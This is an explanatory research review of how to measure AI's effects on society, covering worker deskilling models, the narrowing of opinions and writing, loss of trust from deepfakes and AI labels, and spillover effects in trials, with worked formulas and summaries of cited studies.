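output = skill + α × use − use²

change in skill per year = 0.3 × (1 − use − skill)

Skill is 1 for a worker at full potential, use is the intensity of AI use from 0 to 1, and α is the benefit that AI provides regardless of skill. The use² term means that each additional increase in use helps less. Suppose α is 1 and the decision-maker discounts future output by 10% a year. The best level of use is then 0.125. Output rises by 11% at first, but skill slowly falls to 0.875. After about seven years the worker produces less than before adopting AI, and output eventually settles 1.6% below its original level.

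The early gains still outweigh the later loss for this decision-maker, so a worker might sensibly choose this path. But a manager who cares mainly about the next few years would choose more AI use than the worker would want, and would ignore the value of the worker's skill to other employers. Caosun and Aral call the result an augmentation trap if it leaves the worker worse off than without AI. The model assumes all AI use displaces practice, which doesn't fit the students who learned more by asking for explanations. It would apply better to those who had the chatbot write their essays.

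Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular periods with the AI switched off and record performance with and without it separately. This would keep doctors in practice, and a hospital that started recording performance before it introduced the AI would also have the baseline and repeated tests that researchers need to detect a loss of skill.

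## How can a narrowing of opinion and expression be measured?

Writing or opinions can become more alike without making any one person worse off. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a language model improved individual short stories but made them more similar to each other. Only someone who read many of the stories could notice the loss of variety.

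Each person's change can also be very small. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 10, with an average of 6 and an SD of 2.5. They all consult the same assistant, and each round of advice moves everyone 10% of the way towards 6:

new opinion = old opinion + 0.1 × (6 − old opinion)

| | Start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Person at 7 | 7 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
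| Person at 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| SD | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

The person at 7 moves by only 0.1 in the first round. But everyone's distance from 6 shrinks by a tenth each round, so after five rounds the standard deviation falls from 2.5 to 2.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.5.

In this example, nothing pulls people back towards their original opinions. If they also returned 10% of the way to those opinions after each round, perhaps because they talked to friends, the SD would level off at about 1.3 instead of shrinking towards zero. As in the weekly model, researchers need several measurements to tell these cases apart.

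### Four measures of variety

The standard deviation (SD), or its square, the variance, is the obvious measure for opinions on a numerical scale, but early narrowing is hard to detect with it. If ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a study needs about 700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in SD from 2.5 to 2.25, and about 30 per group for the larger fall after five rounds. Careless answers make the fall look smaller because they add spread that the advice doesn't remove.

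The SD also cannot distinguish a broad range of views from two hostile camps. If half the population is at 3.5 and the other half at 8.5, the SD is 2.5, just as in the example, although only two positions exist. Entropy, which measures how evenly people are divided among distinct positions, would show the difference. Researchers often convert it into an effective number of positions:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

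where pᵢ is the share of people who hold position i. Three equally common positions give an effective number of 3. If 80% of people hold one position and 10% hold each of the others, it is 1.9. Entropy ignores how far apart the positions are, however, and the result depends on how finely researchers divide them.

For longer texts, researchers usually measure average similarity. Software turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content point in similar directions. The similarity of texts A and B is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

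similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The cosine similarity between two texts' embedding vectors is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. But two answers to the same question share a topic, and often a length and tone, so they can score high even if they express different ideas.

Researchers can also compare groups, because the total variance is the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. Suppose the starting population consists of two equally large groups with averages of 4 and 8, each with an SD of 1.5, and an assistant pulls the members of each group towards their own group's average instead of towards 6. After five rounds, the SD within each group has fallen by 41%, but the total SD has fallen by only 12% because the group averages are still 4 and 8.

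None of these measures shows whether agreement is good or bad. Suppose the rating is an estimate of how many homes out of ten in a town have solar panels. Over the five rounds, the share of people within one point of the right answer rises from 31% to 50% if that answer is 6, but falls from 16% to 8% if it is 3. The SD shrinks by the same amount in both cases. For factual questions, researchers therefore need to measure accuracy as well as spread. For questions of value or taste, they need to explain why the lost variety mattered.

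### How alike are the models' answers?

If different AI models gave the same answers to open-ended questions, people couldn't avoid their influence by switching models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested for such similarity by collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 questions of the kind people ask chatbots, such as requests for mottos or product descriptions. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

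Random pairs of answers to different questions had a similarity of only 0.1–0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that almost any sensible answers to the same question would exceed this baseline. They built a stricter baseline from the original study's answers, using pairs that answered the same question with different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models' answers were more alike than the question alone would make them, but the original comparison exaggerated the effect.

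The original study's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported two main clusters of answers, which compared time to a river and to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 2,150 of the original answers by content, 90% used the river, only 3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer comparisons. In 750 answers they collected from 15 newer models, the effective number of comparisons was 6.2 when they included answers that listed several metaphors, but only 1.9 when they counted just the answers that gave one. The choice of which answers to include can therefore more than triple the measured variety.

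The river might also be most people's first choice, since it is a very old metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that most came from AI. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) does compare models with people, using standard creativity tests. According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the study tested 22 models and 102 people. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after the researchers accounted for differences in how the answers were structured.

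Combining several models may add little variety. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) compared a panel of 16 models with 16 answers from a single model on cases with no uniquely correct answer. The panel's effective number of voices was only 0.26 higher. This difference is a lower bound because the single model's answers also varied with the order in which it saw the options.

Models still differ from one another. *The One-Word Census* (2026) scored 105 models on how unusual their one-word answers were, from 1.00 for the most conventional model to 5.30 for the least. The leading American models averaged 1.54 and small open models 2.33. Newer models were not consistently more conventional. Some of the variety is worthless because it comes from wrong answers, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather.

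These studies mostly concern creative choices, and models that write alike may still hold different values. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models were unanimous on 53 of 119 positions and differed to some degree on the other 66. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred the values behind models' and physicians' clinical decisions and measured how much those values differed within each group. The average difference was 0.100 among models (95% confidence interval 0.058 to 0.146) and 0.114 among physicians (0.086 to 0.142). This is not evidence that the models' values varied less than the physicians', but the intervals are too wide to show that they varied equally.

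The clinical study also points out that a patient usually encounters only the one model available at the time. If a hospital chain replaced a hundred doctors with one model, its patients would get less varied judgements even if the models on the market differed as much as doctors do. Researchers therefore need to combine studies of models with data on which models people use.

### Do people's ideas become more alike when they use AI?

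People can ignore or change what a model suggests, so similar answers from models don't necessarily make people's work similar. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 estimates from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. AI use made creative work more alike, by 0.33 standard deviations according to the conference paper *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they listed unusual uses for an object.

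How much AI narrows expression seems to depend on both the tool and how people use it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone or with one of two language models. Writing with the model tuned on human feedback made different authors' essays more alike in wording and content.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested whether people resist this pull when they have a reason to. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote pitches for a camera. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write with or without AI and to earn a bonus for either originality or technical quality.

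Most people with access to AI asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with someone waking up. But people rarely submitted a draft unchanged, and their revisions restored much of the lost variety. People rewarded for originality copied less of the AI's text and produced more varied pitches. The difference for stories was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Even so, the work of people with AI was less varied than that of people writing alone, and the more original work scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

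The story writers outlined their ideas before they got access to AI, so that trial mainly tested how AI affects the way people carry out an idea, and it may have missed some narrowing of the ideas themselves. The bonuses also differed in how people could earn them, because people competed for a few originality prizes but could all earn the quality bonus. Still, the results suggest that a laboratory study without rewards would exaggerate the effect on novelists, who need to stand out, but perhaps not on people writing routine reports.

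### Does the likeness last after the AI is gone?

If people's ideas stay alike after they stop using AI, the tool has changed how they think as well as what they hand in. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT for five days. Both groups worked without it the day before this period, the day after, and about a month later.

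The ChatGPT group did better while it had the tool but had no clear advantage the day after. Its ideas for using everyday objects remained slightly more alike, with an average similarity of 0.36 on day 7 and 0.39 on day 30, compared with 0.33 in the other group on both days. The two groups had been almost equal at the start.

This is weak evidence that the effect lasts. The day-30 result comes from a single task, finding uses for a sponge. The gap was also larger after a month than after a day, which is odd because the effect should fade without the tool. Another measure, the spread of ideas on a two-dimensional map, showed almost no difference between the groups on day 7 (0.38 and 0.37) but a clear one on day 30.

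Similarity scores also make a small study look larger than it is. A group of 31 people forms 465 pairs, but each person belongs to 30 of them. One person with very ordinary ideas can raise the similarity of all 30 pairs, so treating the pairs as independent produces p-values that are far too small. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the effect persists after people stop using AI, but according to Dolan, only a few studies address this and the result is tentative.

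### From expression to opinion

AI may change what people write without changing what they believe. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues gave 1,506 people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

Opinions can change without becoming less varied. If an assistant raised everyone's rating by one point, the average would rise and the standard deviation would stay the same. Opinions narrow only if people far from the assistant's position move more than people close to it, or if people on opposite sides move towards each other. In the eight-week persuasion experiment described earlier, the chatbot argued against each user's own view, which would push opposing sides towards each other, but it had little effect. An experiment designed to detect a shift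 in the average may be too small to detect a change in the spread.

### Groups that include both people and AI agents

People also influence each other, so a group's variety can differ from what experiments on isolated individuals would predict. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), Shiiku and colleagues had 879 people and the model GPT-4o pass on and rework stories in networks of 25 positions, each filled by a person or the model. Some networks contained only people, some only AI, and some both. The AI-only networks produced more varied stories at first, but over time the mixed networks became more varied than the AI-only ones.

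This shows that adding AI to a group doesn't necessarily make the group's work more alike. However, each person contributed only once, so the experiment couldn't show whether someone who reads AI-written stories for months starts to write more like them.

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) studied opinions instead of stories. In its preliminary results, networks that included AI agents ended less polarised, possibly because the agents wrote statements that combined opposing views. Opinions in the human-only networks also moved somewhat closer together overall, but neighbours in those networks agreed with each other least.

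Less polarisation is usually good, but it can reduce the standard deviation of opinions on a numerical scale just as homogenisation does. To tell the two apart, researchers need to see which opinions disappeared. If two hostile camps moderate their views but people still hold many different positions, the standard deviation falls and the effective number of positions can rise. If everyone adopts a compromise drafted by the AI, both measures fall.

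*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups whose members repeatedly described things to each other. The groups did not change steadily as the share rose, so researchers who compare only all-human and all-AI groups cannot predict what happens in mixed groups, which are likely to be the majority in practice.

### What has happened to real writing since 2022?

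Researchers can look for the same narrowing in published text, where they have large samples and years of data from before ChatGPT. But they face problems that experiments avoid: topics and writers change over time, and hardly anyone labels text that AI helped to write.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much writing complexity varied among texts in each month from January 2018, using about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer science abstracts. This variance fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts, it had already been falling, but it then fell faster.

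Because the AI-written texts were not labelled, the researchers used detection software to estimate their share in each month. On Reddit and in the abstracts, a higher share predicted lower variance later, but in the news articles the link was not significant. The Reddit result is less reliable than it looks because the test used the previous 20 months of both measures to predict each month, so it had to estimate about 40 coefficients from little more than 60 months. A new wave of writers or a fashion for a certain kind of story could also affect both the detector's estimates and the variance.

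A second part of the study held topics and authors constant. The researchers had three models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, then compared each text with its rewritten version. Across the collections they tested, rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21–50%, equivalent to a fall of 11–29% in the SD. Most rewritten texts kept a similarity of more than 0.95 to the original, so the models seem to have changed style much more than meaning. (Similarity can miss a small but important change in an argument, because the topic stays the same.)

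The rewriting also blurred differences between groups. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), software that guesses writers' personal characteristics was on average 6 percentage points less accurate after the rewriting. This could hinder a psychologist looking for signs of depression in someone's writing, but help someone who doesn't want an employer to infer their personality from a cover letter.

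Kosch and colleagues reached a different conclusion after studying 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. The papers became harder to read, but this began before their authors could have used ChatGPT. Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence lengths did not become more regular. To check whether new topics alone explained the changes, the researchers looked at function words such as "the" and "of", which writers use whatever their subject. They also compared papers by the same authors over time and adjusted for the conference's growth. They studied the whole collection instead of trying to identify which papers AI had helped to write.

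Papers with richer vocabularies could still become more alike, since every author might adopt the same new words. The researchers measured this more directly by counting phrases that different papers shared. Shared phrasing rose from 2021, before ChatGPT, and was back at its historical level by 2026. This shows that widespread AI use need not lead to lasting uniformity on every measure, but it doesn't contradict the decline on Reddit, because CHI is a single conference where people write for expert reviewers.

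Other studies track words that AI models overuse. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that such words, including equivalents of "emphasize" and "innovative", became more common in news writing in most of the languages after ChatGPT's release. Comparable words that AI does not overuse showed no such rise, so a general change in news language is a less likely explanation. The evidence is still correlational, and a rise in a few words reveals little about whether the rest of the writing has become less varied.

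Such words are also an unreliable measure of AI use over time. Kosch and colleagues cite research by Geng and Trotta showing that several of them became rarer in early 2024, after people learned to recognize them as signs of AI writing. Authors may have removed the words and kept the rest of the AI's text. At CHI, the words peaked around 2024 and then declined, which might mean that authors were hiding their AI use better as much as that they were returning to older habits.

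Researchers can avoid the problem of unlabelled text by studying spontaneous speech, because people talking spontaneously are not pasting in a chatbot's answer. Kosch and colleagues report that Yakura and colleagues found words typical of AI becoming more common in unscripted academic conversation on podcasts. Yakura and colleagues estimated what would have happened without ChatGPT by using a synthetic control, which is comparison data weighted to match the earlier trend. The result suggests that people had picked up the words themselves, either from chatbots or from each other. But two guests who both say "delve" can still disagree, so researchers have to ask people what they think to find out whether their opinions have converged.

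## How would we know that AI was eroding trust?

People who have learned to recognise the words chatbots often use may start to suspect AI even in text that a person wrote. How much this matters depends on whether they lose trust in AI systems, in news and images, in institutions such as courts and parliaments, or in strangers whose honesty they cannot check.

These kinds of trust can move in opposite directions. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed political news to 1,000 people and found that credibility scores from an AI changed their judgements more than likes and shares did. Someone who stops believing newspapers and asks a chatbot which stories are true has lost one kind of trust and gained another, so a single question about "trust" would be hard to interpret.

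Losing trust in something is harmful only if it deserved that trust. People who stop believing fake videos are better off, but they may leave home too late if they also stop believing real footage of an approaching flood. Researchers therefore need to know which of the things people doubt are true.

### Separating suspicion from skill

Signal detection theory offers a way to do this. Researchers show people a mixture of true and false items and record what share of each they accept. The theory assumes that every item makes a more or less plausible impression, that true items seem more plausible on average, and that people accept whatever lies above some cut-off. Two numbers then describe a person's judgements:

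d′ = z(share of true items accepted) − z(share of false items accepted)

c = [z(share of true items accepted) + z(share of false items accepted)] / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first number, d′, measures the ability to tell true from false, and is 0 for someone who guesses. The second, c, measures the general tendency to believe, and is positive for people who lean towards belief and negative for those who lean towards doubt.

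Suppose people at first accept 80% of true items and 30% of false ones, and some years later accept 65% and about 16%.

| | True items accepted | False items accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 80% | 30% | 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Later | 65% | 16% | 0.385 + 0.981 = 1.37 | −0.30 |

People who go from accepting 95% of true items and 61% of false ones to accepting 80% and 30% have become more suspicious, but their ability to tell true from false has not changed (d′ is still 1.37). A study that used only false items would seem to show great progress, because people now fall for about half as many. Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other can mislead too, because the gap widens from 34 to 50 points.

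Whether the extra suspicion does harm depends on how much of what people see is true. With the figures in the table, they would judge this share of items correctly:

| Share of items that are true | Correct earlier | Correct later |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 74% |
| 20% | 72% | 80% |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the ideal c is ln(share true / share false) / d′, which gives the fewest mistakes. The later level of suspicion would be ideal if only about 40% of items were true. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the vast majority of information in an average news diet is accurate, so more doubt would usually cause more mistakes than it prevents. The paper adds that the share of accurate information varies between platforms and topics, and that more scepticism may be appropriate in a crisis.

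### Do warnings and AI-made content lower belief in the truth?

Tulin and colleagues ran this test on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. Some watched a two-minute video about making political disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, some watched one about making art with the same tools, and some watched nothing. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items had happened. Four items were genuine and four were AI-made fakes.

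The disinformation video raised the odds that people would call an item fake by 16%, which is enough to raise a share of 52% to about 56%. There was no sign that this effect was larger for false items than for true ones. The video also did not detectably improve people's ability to tell true items from false ones, with a d′ of 0.14 in this group and 0.12 in the group without a video.

The evidence for increased suspicion is fairly weak. The analysis apparently treated the eight answers from each person as independent. When the researchers instead calculated c for each person, the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.117). People's accuracy was also close to chance, so the test could hardly have shown a decline in their ability to discriminate.

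Practice with examples may work better than a warning. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), participants studied 50 AI-made images and 7 real ones, and their ability to tell the two kinds apart (d′) rose by 0.36. Their response bias (c) moved 0.12 towards calling images AI-generated. This shift was not statistically significant, but it was almost as large as the 0.15 difference between Tulin's disinformation and no-video groups, so the training may also have made people more suspicious.

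AI-made content can also make people doubt what they see next. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, showed 100 people either AI-made or human-made videos, then showed everyone human-made ones. Those who started with AI-made videos doubted the later ones more and felt less socially connected, even though the researchers had disclosed which videos came from AI. Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2025), in *After Deception*, told some of 951 Germans that a recording they had just seen or heard was a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. These people then rated audio-visual media as less credible, while those who had received a genuine recording did not. Both experiments measured immediate reactions, which could have disappeared by the next day.

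An AI label can make people doubt a particular article without raising their general concern about misinformation, as *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found in a survey experiment with 3,861 people in the United Kingdom. Doubt about a single item can still be unwarranted. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that people believed true claims less when the accompanying pictures carried an AI label.

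Asking people whether they think something is fake may not capture all of their doubt. In the three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched a deepfake of someone admitting guilt. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not make them more likely to say that the video was fake, but it did make them think the person was less guilty. That was an improvement because the confession was fake, but the same warning might also make people doubt a real one.

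### A newspaper's quiz and its effects a year later

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that followed people for longer. In early 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 17,199 readers, most of them subscribers, to one of two picture quizzes. Readers got only 28% of the answers right when they had to identify which pictures AI had generated, compared with 88% when they had to identify where pictures had been taken.

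The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 SD and lowered trust in each news source by about 0.05 SD. Trust fell by a similar amount for the *Süddeutsche*, which readers in the other group rated 2.91 out of 3, and for the social network X, which they rated 0.25. Readers seem to have become slightly more suspicious of every source rather than better at choosing which to trust.

However, readers who took the AI quiz used the newspaper more. Their daily visits rose by 2.5% relative to the other group in the first three days, although this effect shrank by more than half within three weeks. After five months, they were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable but harms careful newspapers least, so people trust those newspapers less but have more reason to read them.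 A survey that measured only trust would have missed the increase in readership.

In February 2026, a survey of a different sample found no remaining effect on concern or trust. The estimate for concern was −0.02 SD, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.13 to 0.09, which rules out anything near the original rise. The survey could not establish whether the fall in trust had lasted. Respondents now gave the *Süddeutsche* an average of 2.997 out of 3, which left almost no variation to study, and the estimates for the other sources were uncertain by about 0.12 SD in either direction, more than twice the original fall.

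Other effects of AI-made content may fade faster. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), Petrova describes an experiment by Hameleers and colleagues in which the damage to politicians' reputations had largely faded within a week.

But one quiz or one video is a single push in the weekly model. People who meet AI-made pictures and warnings about them every day might become steadily more suspicious or get used to both. Tulin and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not test repeated exposure, and *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that longitudinal studies of media effects are rare and complex.

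A useful panel study would record how much AI-made content and how many warnings people see, and test the same people on new true and false items every few months. It would also need some fakes of constant quality. Otherwise d′, the measure of how well people tell true items from false ones, could fall because the fakes had improved, even if people's judgement had not worsened.

### Dismissing real evidence as fake

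The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain when they can plausibly dismiss real evidence as fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court. For example, a commander confronted with a video of an unlawful order may say someone cloned the voice. That claim can help the commander in the proceedings even if it doesn't convince the judges.

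Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults, who learned of real political scandals and then read invented responses attributed to the politicians. In one experiment with written reports, 44% of people opposed the politician. According to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, this fell to between 32% and 34% among people who also read a claim that the story was misinformation. Such claims made no significant difference when people had seen the scandal on video.

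A smaller experiment did find an advantage with video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). People who then read a claim that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership ability 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who read an apology. They were also more inclined to think the clip was manipulated.

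Much of that advantage may exist because the apology acknowledged the embarrassing video. The belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22 points. Schiff and colleagues compared making false claims about videos with not responding, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. A new experiment could compare a deepfake claim, an apology and silence.

The deepfake claim had no detectable effect on people's general trust in the media. However, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.42 SD. People who thought the clip was manipulated did trust the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but they may have distrusted the media beforehand.

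People also reject recordings for reasons unrelated to AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a fake recording of Sudan's General al-Burhan and found that only 10.3% mentioned the use of AI. People mostly judged the recording by how well the story fitted their political views. They were often right to distrust this recording, but the same reasoning could lead them to reject a genuine one. To find out whether AI is making denials of genuine recordings more effective, researchers would have to repeat an experiment with comparable genuine videos every year and check whether false claims of a deepfake work better than other denials.

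### Suspecting each other of using AI

People trust a writer less when they know or believe the writer used AI. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that used human-written Airbnb host profiles. Readers trusted hosts less when their profiles were labelled as written with an AI writing assistant. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 later experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust whether or not people already suspected it.

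These experiments show what happens when researchers raise the subject of AI, but in daily life people may not think of it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people formed negative impressions of writers when they knew the messages were AI-generated. When they weren't told about AI use, or were unsure about it, their impressions were overly positive, even though 46% had used generative AI to write messages themselves. This is evidence that suspicion was not widespread at the time, but that may have changed now that AI writing is more common and better known.

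*Is This Book AI-Generated?* also describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people penalise AI-written content only when they believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human work. If this effect holds, distrust between writers and readers might be greatest while AI writing is common but not universal, rather than keep growing with AI use.

Suspicion does the most harm where people are bad at detecting AI. Suppose a teacher cannot tell AI-written essays from honest ones at all. If she starts suspecting 30% of essays instead of 10%, she will suspect three times as many honest pupils and be no better at telling who used AI. To detect such a change, researchers could give readers unlabelled messages written by people and measure every year how much the readers trust the writers. They should also ask writers how often others wrongly accuse them of using AI.

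### What long-running surveys can show

Long-running surveys of trust show that most of the decline in the United States came before generative AI. According to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* (2025), 68% to 72% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in the 1970s. The figure was 53% in 1997, 40% in 2020 and 28% in 2025. Fischer (2026) reports in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* that it rose to 33% in 2026. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes the rise mainly to Republicans.

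Confidence in institutions as a whole has a similar history. It has averaged below 30% for five years in a row, according to Saad's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026). Those five years began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

There is no good evidence that AI caused any part of these declines, and larger swings in the surveys could hide an effect. When about half of people trust something, a fall of 0.05 SD, as in the German experiment, is about 2 percentage points. By comparison, Eddy and Shearer of the Pew Research Center report that the share of Americans with at least some trust in national news organisations fell by 11 points in the months after March 2025. By September 2026, trust had risen again, from 44% to 50% among Republicans and from 69% to 73% among Democrats (Pew Research Center, 2026), although AI-made content was not becoming rarer during that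 year. The recovery doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because trust might have risen further without it.

The wording of a question can affect measured trust more than several years of change in opinion. In June 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 17% of Americans had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in newspapers. That September, nearly twice as many had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust in the mass media. The questions differ in subject and answer scale, so the gap is not evidence that trust changed over the summer.

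YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) points in the opposite direction from Gallup and Pew. YouGov asks about individual outlets and subtracts the share of people who find each one untrustworthy from the share who find it trustworthy. The average fell from +9 in 2025 to +6 in 2026, although the list of outlets also changed slightly. Organisations that need to change a question can ask a random half of respondents the old version and the other half the new one, which shows how much of a change in the results comes from the wording.

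Differences between age groups are also hard to interpret. Gallup found that 43% of Americans aged 65 and over trusted the media in its recent surveys, compared with at most 28% in any younger group. People might become more trusting as they age, or later generations might trust less throughout their lives. Ageing alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the age groups trusted the media at similar rates in the early 2000s.

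Even if younger people use AI more and are less trusting than older people, the gap in trust could have many other causes, such as growing up with social media and partisan news. Researchers would have to check whether the gap widened after 2022 by more than its earlier trend would predict. If it did, they would still need to know whether trust fell most among the young people who saw the most AI-made content, and whether those people had already been losing trust before they saw it.

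## How can an effect on everyone be measured when almost no one is unexposed?

Comparing young people who see a lot of AI-made content with those who see little would miss any loss of trust that both groups share. If people in general become quicker to suspect each other, they will also be quicker to suspect someone who never uses AI. When one person's AI use affects people who do not use it, researchers call the effect spillover.

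*All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) reports interviews with 17 students, 13 of whom said that asking classmates for help now often involved AI, whether or not they used it themselves. One student who avoided AI said that friends sent her AI-generated code when she asked for a hint. A study would count her as a non-user, although AI had changed how she learned. Similarly, if AI lets firms manage with fewer accountants, accountants who never use it face the same competition for the remaining jobs as those who do.

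### How a trial can find 0.02 when the loss is 0.26

Suppose that using AI lowers a person's score on some outcome by 0.02 SD, and that other people's use lowers it for everyone by 0.30 SD times the share of users:

change in score = −0.02 × own use − 0.30 × share of people using AI

Own use is 1 for users and 0 for non-users. The table shows the change in SD since before AI.

| Share using AI | Non-users | Users | Difference | Average of everyone |
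|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.064 |
| 50% | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| 80% | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.02 | −0.256 |

At 80% adoption, a randomised trial of individuals would find a loss of 0.02 SD, while the average person has lost about 0.26. The trial correctly measures only what happens to one person who starts or stops using AI while everyone else carries on. Adding participants would only make the 0.02 more precise. By Lehr's rule, detecting a loss that small would take 40,000 people per group, so most trials would report no significant effect. Difference-in-differences has the same problem, because it treats the non-users' loss of 0.24 as something that would have happened without AI.

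Spillover can also make AI look better than it is. If an assistant helps pupils outcompete their classmates for a fixed number of university places, a trial will find that it improves their chances, even though every place they gain is one that somebody else loses.

The few direct checks have found little spillover. In the Chinese county, having more AI users in a class had no clear effect on the marks of pupils who never used AI. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a trial that gave some patients a chatbot, found no sign that seeing these patients changed how doctors treated others. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compared academics whose writing showed signs of AI use with academics whose writing did not. Excluding members of the comparison group who had links to AI users did not remove the large gain in productivity, but the paper notes that this check does not set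 an upper limit on spillover.

All three checks tested for spillover through a known link, such as a shared classroom, doctor or co-author. An effect on a whole profession or on public debate would reach people with and without such links, so these checks could not detect it.

### Facebook, one user at a time and one college at a time

Social media is the closest precedent because researchers have studied both individuals who left a platform and whole communities that gained access to one. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of individuals, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid about a quarter of the users to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, and the rest to stay off for only the first week. Compared with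 the one-week group, those who left for six weeks felt better by 0.060 standard deviations on Facebook and 0.041 on Instagram. The Instagram result was not significant after a correction for testing many outcomes.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, studied whole colleges instead. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages before it opened to the public in September 2006. They combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with a long-running student health survey. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, which they equate to a rise in depression from 25% to 27%. This average covers everyone at the college, including students who never joined, so it includes any spillover within the college.

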